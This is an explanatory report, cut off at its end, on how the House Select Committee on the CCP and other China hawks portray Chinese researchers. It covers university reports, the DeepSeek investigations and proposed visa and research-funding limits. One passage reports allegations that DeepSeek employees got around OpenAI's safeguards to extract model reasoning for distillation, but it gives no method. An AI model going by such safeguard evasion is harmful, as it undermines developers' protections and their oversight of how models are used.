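# How the House Select Committee on the CCP and China Hawks in Congress Portray Chinese Researchers

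## What is the Select Committee, and who are the China hawks in Congress?

The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), whose full official name also refers to the party's "strategic competition" with the United States, is a temporary investigative committee of the US House of Representatives. The House created it in January 2023, by 365 votes to 65, to study China's economic, technological and security progress under the CCP. Much of its work is on subjects unrelated to universities, including American investment in Chinese firms, the fentanyl trade and forced labour. But its Republican leaders also say that American technology reaches China's military through Chinese students and researchers, and several bills in Congress are based on that claim.

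People on both sides of the argument tend to conflate accusations against the Chinese party-state, against Chinese institutions such as universities or companies, and against people of Chinese nationality or ancestry. A charge that is true of the party-state may be false of nearly every student from China, so it helps to ask whom each claim is about.

A "China hawk" is a lawmaker or adviser who wants a harder American policy towards China. The term describes a position and is not necessarily an insult. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who first chaired the committee, is as clear an example as any. In his floor speech for the founding resolution, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023), Gallagher recalled that the diplomat George Kennan had called the Soviet threat the greatest task American diplomacy ever faced, and said that the CCP was "an even greater test". Harris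 reported in *GOP pick to lead House China committee vows to win* (2023) that Gallagher also vowed to use a bipartisan committee to win a "new Cold War".

Gallagher left the House in April 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over as chair. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, for three years. He stepped down in January 2026 while running for the Senate (The Washington Times, 2026). Ro Khanna, whose California district covers part of Silicon Valley, replaced him.

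Many China hawks in Congress are not on the committee, and they have made some of the toughest proposals about Chinese students. In 2020, before the committee existed, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wanted to keep Chinese nationals out of American graduate programmes in science and engineering. In March 2025, Representative Riley Moore of West Virginia introduced a bill to end student visas for Chinese nationals.

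### Powers and publications

The House created the Select Committee through *H. Res. 11* (2023), which gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". Unlike a standing committee such as Foreign Affairs, it cannot amend a bill and send it to the full House. It can only investigate, hold hearings, write letters, publish reports and make recommendations. The Speaker appoints up to 16 members, at most seven of them after consulting the minority leader, so the party that controls the House also controls the committee. The resolution does not mention universities or students. Research security (rules meant to stop foreign states from misusing research) falls under technology, and the American Institute of Physics' *House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* lists it among the committee's main subjects.

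The Select Committee on the CCP still has a good deal of power. Under its *Rules of the Select Committee* for 2025 and 2026, the chair alone can issue subpoenas, which legally compel people to hand over documents or testify. The House also let the committee study intelligence agencies' sources and methods when they are relevant to its subject, and attach a classified annex to a public report. Outside readers therefore can't always tell whether members saw more evidence than they published.

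The committee influences law indirectly, through recommendations to the standing committees and bills that its members introduce in their own names. In March 2024, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A standing committee took up the bill, and a version of it became law the following month. Charles Hutzler, in ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024), judged that the committee might already have done its most consequential work, which was to make American policy towards China more confrontational.

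"The committee found" can mean several things, and newspapers are not always careful about which. A formal committee report needs a majority vote at a meeting. The committee records how each member voted, and any member may attach a dissent. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), on university research, is labeled a "majority staff report" on its cover, which means that Republican staff of the Select Committee and the House education committee wrote it for the majority. It did not have the standing of a formal committee report. The April 2025 report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek came out under the names of both Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, so Democrats share responsibility for it.

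Members also act on their own account, and the Democrats have their own staff and website. In September 2026, after a hearing on a binding US–China agreement about catastrophic AI risks, Khanna began pressing leading Chinese AI companies (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Moolenaar, who takes a rather different view of talking to Beijing, warned at an event in November that there are "real limits" to dialogue and that the CCP would love to have more of it while carrying on as before, according to his office's write-up, *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026). Both men were speaking for themselves, since the committee has no position on talking to Beijing.

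### Terms used in the debate

The argument for limiting research ties with China is that American scientists publish research with military uses, Chinese institutions take part in it or read it, and the Chinese state passes the results to its armed forces. People who make this argument use different terms for each step.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Software that recognises objects in a video can steer a delivery robot or pick out a target for a drone. Much of AI is dual-use, as are lasers and advanced semiconductors. The label describes the technology, so we can infer little from it about a particular researcher's intentions.

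Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's strategy of putting civilian science and industry to military use. *CCP on the Quad*, written by Republican staff, says the strategy applies to every Chinese institution that does research and development, though to very different degrees. It sorts China's defence-linked universities roughly as follows.

| Group of universities | Tie to the military, according to the staff |
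|---|---|
| Military universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology | Answer directly to China's top military body |
| The "Seven Sons of National Defense" | Answer to the ministry that drives military-civil fusion; as many as half of their PhD graduates go into the defence sector |
| About 60 universities under joint supervision by the state's defence-science agency, including Tsinghua and Peking | The agency seeks to use them for defence purposes |
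| Civilian universities with defence features | Have defence laboratories, designated defence research areas or security credentials; over 150 universities hold such credentials |

A rule covering only military universities would affect few people who apply to study in America, but one that included Tsinghua and Peking, the two most famous universities in China, would affect many of the country's best science students, most of whom have presumably never been involved in a weapons project.

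The US government already judges visa applicants by whether their institutions support China's military-civil fusion strategy. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in 2020, restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied, worked or done research at such an institution. *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes visa refusals for students from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The first two belong to the Seven Sons but the third doesn't, so in practice the restriction has reached beyond that group.

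Talent programmes are Chinese state schemes that recruit scientists working abroad. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. The Republican staff count hundreds of others, and write that participants must often share sensitive research and lead projects in China while keeping their posts abroad. China claims it recruited more than 60,000 overseas experts between 2008 and 2016. They were of various nationalities, so a talent programme member is not necessarily a Chinese researcher.

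The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has been on it since 2019, so an American firm must apply for permission to sell it advanced chips. The list governs exports and generally doesn't stop an American professor from publishing a paper with someone at a listed university.

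In September 1985, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Such research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify work that national security required it to control. So if a mathematician with a Pentagon grant proves an unclassified theorem with a colleague in Shanghai and they publish it, the directive gives no grounds for objection. *CCP on the Quad*, a report by the committee's staff, blames "a lack of legal guardrails" for much of what it criticizes, which means it largely objects to collaboration the law allows.

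### How many people this concerns

The standard count of students from China in the United States comes from Open Doors, a yearly survey that the non-profit Institute of International Education runs with State Department support. Childs (2026), in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*, put the number at 254,458 in the academic year 2025/26, 4% lower than the year before. Of these, 114,043 were graduate students and 74,594 were undergraduates. Another 61,545 had finished or nearly finished their courses and were working under Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students take jobs in their field for a limited time.

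The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen for six years in a row and is now almost a third below its 2019/20 peak of 372,532, according to Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026). Most of the drop is among undergraduates, whose number has halved. Graduate students worry the hawks most, because they do much of the laboratory work in American universities. Their number has fallen least, by about 17%, and their share of the Chinese total has risen from roughly 37% to 45%.

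About half of the Chinese students are in science and engineering. 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the new data, reports 23.3% in mathematics and computing, 18% in engineering and 10.8% in the physical and life sciences. That comes to 52%, somewhat below the 57% that the institute reports for all international students. The institute may count a few smaller fields as well, so the two figures may not be comparable.

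In 2012/13, 29% of Chinese students studied business, by far the most popular choice, and 11.2% studied mathematics or computing. Business has since fallen to 10.7%. Roughly 59,000 Chinese students now study mathematics or computing, the fields closest to AI.

Open Doors counts scholars, such as postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics, separately from students. China was the largest source of scholars in 2024/25, with 25,983 of 116,540, according to the Institute of International Education's *2025 International Scholars Annual Data Release* (2026), the latest available. The number from China was 11% higher than a year earlier, while student numbers fell. Of scholars from all countries, 78% worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. None of these counts includes American citizens of Chinese descent, who also feature in the dispute.

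### The decision in January 2027

A select committee lasts only as long as the Congress that sets it up. The House renewed this one in January 2025. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so they will decide in January whether to renew it again.

In a statement of 9 November, Moolenaar pointed to nearly four years of bipartisan work and argued that competition over AI and Chinese pressure on American allies make the next two years critical (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The next day he said the committee had succeeded primarily because it was bipartisan. That description fits the TikTok bill and the DeepSeek report. It fits the university investigation less well, since its main product was a report by one party's staff, although members of both parties took part in a hearing on research security in July 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

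Gregory Meeks of New York, the Democrat likely to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, would rather bring the China committee under Foreign Affairs. He says Foreign Affairs is ready to oversee the administration's China policy itself, according to the Taiwanese news report *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (Newtalk新聞, 2026).

Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, and the consultant Michael Wessel argue for keeping the committee but changing its purpose in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*. They agree with sceptics that the committee has no jurisdiction of its own and overlaps with standing committees and two existing China commissions. But they argue that each standing committee handles only its own part of China policy, and that somebody in Congress should look at the whole. Their new mandate for the committee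 would cover American domestic renewal, subsidised Chinese exports, human rights, alliances, and cooperation with China on problems such as AI and climate change. They would also change its name and its rhetoric to avoid "demagoguery and anti-Asian racism".

Research security is not one of their five headings. If Democratic leaders followed this plan, the committee would survive, but it could well stop leading the House campaign about Chinese students and researchers. A Democratic chair would take over the subpoena power and the majority staff. Any bill that has not become law when the old Congress ends in early January lapses, whatever they decide about the committee, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

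## What do the university and DeepSeek reports say about Chinese researchers?

The Select Committee makes most of its accusations about researchers in its work on universities, which began with *CCP on the Quad* in September 2024. Its reports on Chinese AI, beginning with *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025, mostly attribute China's progress to copied models and American chips, and hardly mention Chinese students.

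### Counting papers

*CCP on the Quad*, a report by Republican staff, counts 8,829 scientific papers from 2014 to 2024 that acknowledged funding from the US Defense Department and had at least one author at a Chinese institution, usually a university. It counts another 185 that acknowledged funding from US intelligence agencies. The yearly number peaked in 2018, and the staff expected a little over 500 in 2024. Similar searches found more than 30,000 papers with funding from the National Science Foundation, which supports civilian research, and more than 70,000 for the US government as a whole.

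These totals don't take researchers' nationality into account. The staff link to the searches behind the two larger totals, and those searches select papers by funder and by the country of the authors' institutions. A professor from Shanghai who works in Michigan therefore counts as American.

The staff explain in a footnote that the Pentagon typically pays a researcher to work on a topic, and that researcher then brings in others for part of the project or for a single paper. So not every paper represents a Pentagon grant to China, because all the Pentagon's money may have gone to the American authors.

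The staff write that the "vast majority" of the papers are advanced research in dual-use, critical or emerging technologies. Their chart sorts the papers into 16 strategic fields, and the counts add up to all 8,829 papers. The chart has no row for papers that don't belong in a strategic field.

| Field in the staff's chart | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced materials | 2,194 | 25% |
| Biology and biotechnology | 1,759 | 20% |
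| Microelectronics | 1,106 | 13% |
| Atomic and molecular physics, and optics | 904 | 10% |
| AI and autonomy | 695 | 8% |
| Hypersonics, nuclear and high-energy physics, directed energy | 121 | 1.4% |
| Eight other fields, including computing, space and renewable energy | 2,050 | 23% |

The "vast majority" claim reflects how broad the list is. The list includes biology and renewable energy, and it is hard to think of much Pentagon-backed science that would fall outside it.

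The 121 papers on hypersonics, nuclear physics and directed energy (weapons such as lasers), 1.4% of the total, are in the fields that the staff single out as directly relevant to weapons. The share of papers with military uses is probably higher. In what they call a small sample, the staff also found papers on explosives and rocket fuels, on tracking underwater targets and on detecting fast-moving targets by radar, most of which are probably counted in other rows.

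More than 2,000 papers had a coauthor in what the staff call China's defence research and industrial base. Their broad definition covers the army's own institutes and the weapons makers, but also Huawei and every university that the defence-science agency jointly supervises, so it would seem to include a chemist at Peking University.

The most worrying numbers come from a US Naval Criminal Investigative Service study that the staff cite. The study covered grants from the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force between 2019 and 2024. It linked roughly half of about 5,000 papers with a Chinese partner to China's defence base, and counted 85 collaborations with the country's main nuclear weapons complex. Those 85 are a small share of the total, but a defender of open science would find them the hardest to justify.

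### Know-how and the case studies

A coauthored paper proves that people worked together, but not who learned what from whom, and the American side may have gained as much as the Chinese side. The results are also public, so a Chinese naval engineer can read a paper on underwater tracking whether or not anybody in China helped write it.

The staff answer this with the best argument in the report, which is that research produces a great deal of practical knowledge that never gets published. A paper on a new material, for example, may leave out the fifty failed attempts and the trick that finally made the crystal grow. People who work together learn these things from each other. The staff argue that when the government pays for research, it is also paying for its researchers' expertise and has a right to protect it.

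They also argue that the rules are inconsistent. Tianjin University is on the Entity List, so it can't freely buy some American technology, yet an American professor can help it develop something more advanced as long as the work counts as fundamental research. That does look like a gap, at least for research closely related to weapons.

A count of papers can't measure know-how, so the argument depends on six case studies of unnamed researchers at American universities. All six held at least one senior post at a Chinese research institution while receiving federal money, and at least five joined a Chinese talent programme. The staff picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such careers are among the thousands of coauthors.

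The AI case is "Researcher 2," a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2002 to 2020 who ran a laboratory there on computer vision and autonomous systems. Over three decades he received at least $30 million in federal grants, some of it from the Pentagon for work on robot autonomy and robots for intelligence and surveillance.

He built a second career in China over the same years. In 2004 he founded an institute near Wuhan. In 2017 he started an AI company in Los Angeles that drew on work funded by a half-million-dollar federal grant. He soon moved the company to China, where it raised over $60 million from state-owned enterprises. By autumn 2020 he had returned to China full-time. He took chairs at Tsinghua and Peking universities and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed body that aims to build AI with the full range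 of human abilities. He has compared its importance to that of China's early nuclear bomb and satellite programme.

The institute has recruited more than 30 leading scientists who studied at American and British universities, many of them from his UCLA team or from US government programmes. Its staff have coauthored at least seven recent papers that acknowledge Pentagon funding. UCLA told the committee that he had received no outside research funding through the university since he went on leave in November 2020, and that he retired in 2022.

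This case roughly fits the know-how argument, since an expert trained partly on American public money took his knowledge, along with colleagues, to a Chinese state project. But the staff don't trace any particular Pentagon-funded result to a Chinese weapon, and they sometimes word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. They write in the main text that the Wuhan institute was "designed to transfer military technology", but in a footnote they say local party officials supported an institute "ostensibly for international academic exchange", which in effect became a place for Chinese scholars to work on military AI.

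He was also a senior professor and grant holder throughout, so his case is more relevant to rules for grant holders than to rules for students. Anyone writing either kind of rule also has to consider the researchers who stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, cites studies of top AI papers that found authors originally from China contribute at least as much to American output as authors from the United States.

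The case under the heading "Fourth Generation Nuclear Weapons Technology" is weaker than the heading suggests. Researcher 1 led a team in China that made metallic nitrogen. The link to weapons rests on Chinese media reports, which said the material held ten times the energy of TNT and might one day make such weapons possible. He told the committee that he had ended his Chinese collaborations about four years earlier. He still receives federal money.

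The staff portray Huawei more negatively than any of the six researchers. Leaked documents showed in May 2024 that Huawei was the only funder of a research prize run by Optica, a professional society for optics, and that Optica had hidden this at Huawei's request. Researcher 3, a former Berkeley laser scientist, was Optica's president in 2021. The staff find this alarming but don't say that the researcher knew about the arrangement.

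### The universities' answers and the staff's proposals

The staff also investigated three institutes that American universities run jointly with Chinese partners: Berkeley's with Tsinghua, Georgia Tech's with Tianjin University, and the University of Pittsburgh's with Sichuan University. American professors teach and do research there, and many of them hold U.S. federal grants. Some of the evidence is serious, such as the Pittsburgh institute dean's work on cooling and heating technology with Chinese military aviation bodies. The staff's objection that students at that institute attend a national security day and military training is thin, since they concede that both are common at universities across China.

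Under pressure, Georgia Tech decided to close its institute, and Berkeley began to give up ownership of its institute. American universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year, and the staff accused both universities of failing to do so on time. Berkeley replied that its institute was a separate legal entity, and that it hadn't at first recognised Tsinghua's fundraising foundation as foreign because the foundation was based in America. Georgia Tech said it had "unintentionally omitted" a $17 million contract, which it reported in January 2024, eight years late.

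None of the report's four recommendations would keep out Chinese students. The staff want Congress to bar federally funded researchers from any collaboration with China's army, the Seven Sons and similar bodies. For dual-use and other critical research, they would extend the ban to the roughly 60 universities that the defence-science agency helps to supervise. They want some of these limits to continue after a grant ends. The rest mostly concerns enforcement and the disclosure of foreign money.

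One passage focuses more on individuals, recommending that agencies tighten the rules on sensitive research for "all individuals affiliated with foreign countries of concern" and screen everyone who will work on a grant. If "affiliated" means employed by a Chinese institution, this extends the same idea, but if it includes citizenship, the tighter rules would cover every Chinese graduate student in the laboratory.

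The Select Committee published two more reports on universities in September 2025. *Fox in the Henhouse* covers Defense Department research funding, and the other report covers joint institutes. The committee published a report on Harvard in August 2026.

### *DeepSeek Unmasked*

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, rivalled those of the leading American developers. The committee published a bipartisan report on DeepSeek that April. The evidence for some of the report's four accusations is much better than for others.

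Part of the charge about user data is easy to prove, because DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it sends users' data to China, where the law can compel companies to share data with the state. The committee adds that security researchers found code linking DeepSeek's login page to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee concedes that nobody has confirmed how much data passes that way.

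The committee cites a test in which DeepSeek's chatbot suppressed or altered its answers to 85% of politically sensitive questions. The Republican press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), reports this as more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses, without mentioning that the test covered only sensitive questions.

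The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can produce a model with similar abilities at a much lower cost. The committee's main public evidence was a letter in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the committee didn't publish the underlying data. The committee also called the copying unlawful, although the rule it quotes is from OpenAI's terms of use, which are a contract.

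The two parties differed in how sure they were about DeepSeek's training. The Republican side, which calls the committee the House Select Committee on China, said DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), released the same day, uses the words "was likely trained", which is closer to the report. The Democrats' release also leaves out the 85% figure.

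Experts disagreed at the time about how DeepSeek had trained R1, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. The case for copying has since become much stronger. In February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee a memo alleging that DeepSeek was still copying, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, states that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3, the model R1 is built on. The committee seems to have been right about the copying, even if it couldn't show this publicly in 2025.

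The committee relies on an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. Half of these were H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules, and the committee recommends extending the rules to cover them. The other 30,000 were restricted types when the report came out, but some may have been bought before the restrictions began. The committee also writes that Singapore charged three people over illegal exports of chips to DeepSeek. The headline of the news story it cites is more cautious and refers to a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

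The DeepSeek report spends little time on the company's staff. It presents the founder, Liang Wenfeng, as the man who really controls the company behind a complicated ownership structure. It also mentions that he studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms, though this describes the professor's work rather than Liang's. The company has premises in a subsidised technology district whose official plan invokes "Xi Jinping Thought", the Chinese Communist Party's guiding ideology. The Republican and Democratic press releases describe the company itself as "ideologically aligned" with Xi Jinping Thought, and both misspell Liang's name. The report mentions DeepSeek's other employees mainly as people who opened accounts under false names.

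The recommendations concern export controls, a ban on government purchases of Chinese models, security standards and military planning. None would restrict students or researchers. The recommendations mention researchers once, in a suggestion that US agencies monitoring Chinese AI might identify the people and organisations most important to its progress.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

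For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to look up the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, including 31 who had spent just one year in the United States. The argument for limits on Chinese students would be stronger if American universities had trained most of DeepSeek's staff.

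Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation. They were the most cited group, and most are now in China, so a hawk can fairly reply that the American-trained minority matters out of proportion to its size.

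The percentages are less precise than they look, because OpenAlex has to work out which papers belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American employers that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer centre, so some profiles probably combine several people. Such mistakes would tend to add foreign affiliations that an author never had, which would make the true homegrown share even higher than reported.

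Zegart and Johnston share the committee's worry about people leaving, and they describe a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. But they draw a different lesson, that the United States should compete harder to attract and keep foreign researchers. A Hoover Institution summary of the study says that visa restrictions on Chinese students could backfire by speeding up China's own training of talent. American visa rules also could not have stopped the 145 from training in China.

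The committee's latest report on Chinese AI doesn't address the question of training. The House Select Committee on China announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) that Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, released the report on 20 November 2026. It is about American companies that build their products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

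In the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. They also say state money lets Chinese developers charge prices that American developers struggle to match. The claim about extraction gives little support to the case against Chinese students, because a company in Hangzhou can extract a model's outputs through proxy accounts without sending anyone to an American university. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The recommendations come under five headings, none of which is about visas, students or university research.

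## What limits on Chinese students and researchers have been proposed, and what became of them?

Congress hasn't passed any of the recent bills that would keep Chinese students out of American universities, and it dropped the toughest recent proposal on research partnerships. Presidents and the Pentagon have done more, through visa policy and pressure on universities. The measures differ greatly in whom they cover, and the table lists them roughly from the broadest criteria to the narrowest.

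| Whom it catches | Measure | Sponsor and date | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese nationals who want to study or do research | Stop CCP VISAs Act | Moore and Moody, March 2025 | In committee, summer 2026 |
| All nationals of "adversarial" countries who want to study | Student Visa Integrity Act | Gill and Tuberville, January 2026 | Introduced |
| Chinese nationals in certain fields | Ban on graduate study in science and engineering | Cotton, 2020 | Lapsed |
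| Graduate students and researchers with ties to certain Chinese institutions | Proclamation 10043 | Trump, 2020 | In force |
| Researchers with "hostile" foreign affiliations who want federal money | SAFE Research Act | Moolenaar, 2025 | Passed the House, then dropped in December 2025 |
| Federally funded work with blacklisted bodies and their associates | SIRA Act | Moolenaar and Banks, May 2026 | Not passed by late October 2026 |
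| Anyone applying for federal research money, who must disclose foreign ties | National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 | Trump, 2021; continued by Biden | In force |

### A ban on all Chinese students

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* (2025) would deny nationals of the People's Republic of China any F, J or M visa "for the purpose of conducting research or pursuing a course of study". Those visas cover academic students, exchange visitors and vocational students. The bill has no exceptions, so it would apply equally to a dissident who wanted to study poetry and an engineer from a missile laboratory.

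Riley Moore, the sponsor, gave his reasons in a press release, *Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act* (Office of Rep. Riley Moore, 2025). He said that America had "literally invited the CCP to spy on our military" and cited several criminal cases involving Chinese students. He also said that nearly 300,000 Chinese nationals come on student visas every year, though that figure is closer to total enrollment than to annual arrivals. Brandon Gill of Texas, a cosponsor, called many of these students "state-sponsored spies".

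Senator Ashley Moody of Florida made a better argument, because hers doesn't assume that the students are disloyal. She said that Chinese law forces citizens to help with intelligence work, and that those who refuse put themselves and their families at risk. But the same law applies to Chinese engineers on work visas at American chip companies, whom the bill would not affect.

Moody introduced a bill with the same text, the U.S. Senate's *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* (2025), on the same day. Moore gathered 14 cosponsors, all Republicans, according to AIP's *Stop Chinese Communist Prying by Vindicating Intellectual Safeguards in Academia*. The House bill went to the Judiciary Committee and was still there in July 2026, according to Policy Soup's *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025*.

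Rep. Brandon Gill introduced a broader bill in January 2026, and Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama sponsored it in the Senate. Most of the changes described in *Rep. Gill Bill Restores Integrity in Student Visa Program* (Office of Rep. Brandon Gill, 2026) concern visa administration, such as firm end dates and more in-person interviews, but the bill would also stop nationals of adversarial countries from studying in the United States. Tuberville named China and Iran as adversarial countries.

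BillTrack50 lists 15 sponsors of Moore's bill. Moolenaar isn't among them, and he doesn't appear to have endorsed a full ban. The limits he has proposed are narrower, though several still depend on nationality.

### The March 2025 letters and what the universities answered

Five days after Moore introduced his bill, Moolenaar wrote to the presidents of Carnegie Mellon, Purdue, Stanford, Illinois, Maryland and the University of Southern California (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairman Moolenaar Demands Transparency from Universities on National Security Risks*, 2025). He gave them less than two weeks to list every university their Chinese students had previously attended and to say who paid for the students' studies, what they researched and in which laboratories. He also asked how many returned to China and whether they then worked for companies such as Huawei.

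Moolenaar argued that universities had become dependent on Chinese tuition fees and were training people who would take their knowledge home. He cited a Harvard study in which only 25% of Chinese graduate students intended to settle in the West. Nearly half planned to work in America for a while before leaving, and the other quarter planned to leave straight after graduating. He complained that the United States was failing to retain these students, but that concern supports making residence permits easier to get as much as it supports issuing fewer visas.

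*CCP on the Quad*, a report by the Republican staff, had called joint institutes "sophisticated conduits" for American technology. Moolenaar now wrote that the student visa system had become "a Trojan horse for Beijing", which implies that the students are hidden soldiers. He added that the system gave "unrestricted access" to top research institutions, although Proclamation 10043 had restricted that access since 2020.

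*From Ph.D. to PLA*, a third report on universities from September 2025 by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used the universities' answers. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military.) Its most concrete findings are about money. One university had 1,139 Chinese graduate students in paid posts and paid 402 of them from federal grants or contracts. The committee wrote that all 402 were "conducting sensitive research", but the figures it quotes cover only who paid them and where they worked. About 90 of the 402 worked outside the engineering and science colleges.

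By then the committee had reversed its earlier complaint about tuition and was objecting that Chinese students paid too little. At another university, Chinese nationals made up over 20% of PhD students but brought in 0.2% of the PhD programmes' net tuition revenue. Both complaints can be true, since undergraduates and master's students often pay full fees. But research assistants are paid for their work, and the committee counts what taxpayers spend on these students without counting the research taxpayers get in return.

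To find military ties, the committee checked whether the students had attended universities in any of three groups: the Seven Sons of National Defense, a similar group linked to the arms industry, and the universities that the defence-science agency helps to run, such as Peking and Tsinghua. For many of the thousands of students the committee describes as having "direct ties" to the Chinese military, the only tie may be a degree from a large general university.

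The finding about the Seven Sons is more serious. Beihang, one of the seven, had former students at all six American universities. Some of the Seven Sons alumni were graduate students, the people Proclamation 10043 was meant to keep out. The committee blames the Biden administration for not enforcing the proclamation.

Many of the recommendations follow from this. The committee proposes writing the proclamation into law and refusing visas to people affiliated with any of the three groups, with Chinese defence companies, or with firms such as Huawei and Tencent. It also proposes excluding members of talent programmes and students funded by the China Scholarship Council, a state body that pays for study abroad.

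Other recommendations in the same list are based on nationality. The committee wants to "prohibit or limit" graduate study of sensitive technologies by nationals of adversary countries, and to bar Chinese nationals from US government-supported laboratories. If the second recommendation were applied literally, all 402 students at that one university would lose their posts, including any who had never been to a Chinese defence university.

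Two of the universities changed their policies without a law requiring it. Illinois told Moolenaar in July 2025 that it would end its engineering institute with Zhejiang University, its joint degrees with Chinese universities and six agreements that gave Chinese applicants priority. Purdue banned funding and visiting scholars from adversary countries.

### Limits on federal research money

Moolenaar's bills would limit who may receive or use federal research money. The House included his SAFE Research Act in its version of the annual defence bill for 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics, the act would have denied federal funds to researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" and kept them barred for five years after they ended the tie, unless they ended it within 90 days of the act's passage.

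What counted as a tie was less clear. The University of Washington (2025) read the bill as covering collaboration with graduate students from certain countries, as well as study-abroad programmes and conferences. If that reading is right, a professor could have lost federal funding for supervising a Chinese doctoral student. In a letter that the Association of American Universities published, the presidents of two large university associations asked the negotiators to strike the whole provision, arguing that its definitions would in practice force universities to drop many foreign partners.

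More than 750 scholars signed a separate letter of protest. Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, and the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) credited this campaign with the result. The negotiators kept a much narrower rule. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes it as a limit on Pentagon funding for people who receive support from a body on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions it considers a security concern.

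Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, would bar using federal research money to work with an entity on any of more than a dozen government blacklists, or with "an individual associated with such an entity". The lists include the Entity List and the Section 1286 list. An agency could waive the ban case by case if it told Congress within 30 days.

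The SIRA Act doesn't mention nationality, so an American employed by Huawei would be off limits while a Chinese chemist from an unlisted university would not. Its weak point is that it doesn't define "associated". The White House science office would have to decide in its guidance whether the word covers someone who graduated from Beihang five years ago and now works in Indiana. The law firm Choate (2026) expects that universities will have to screen coauthors, visitors and students.

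Coauthorship alone would count as collaboration if it was part of a federally funded project. The Pentagon's rules for fundamental research are less strict. Under them, the Pentagon treats coauthorship as useful evidence about risk, but not as sufficient reason to refuse a grant.

Moolenaar describes the bill more broadly than it is written. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) reports that he wanted universities to make sure they were "not working with Chinese researchers on dual-use technologies". At a research security event in July, he brought up five Chinese nationals caught outside a military camp in Michigan, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). A rule about research grants would not have affected them. On 19 October, he was still asking Congress to pass the bill.

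### What the executive did

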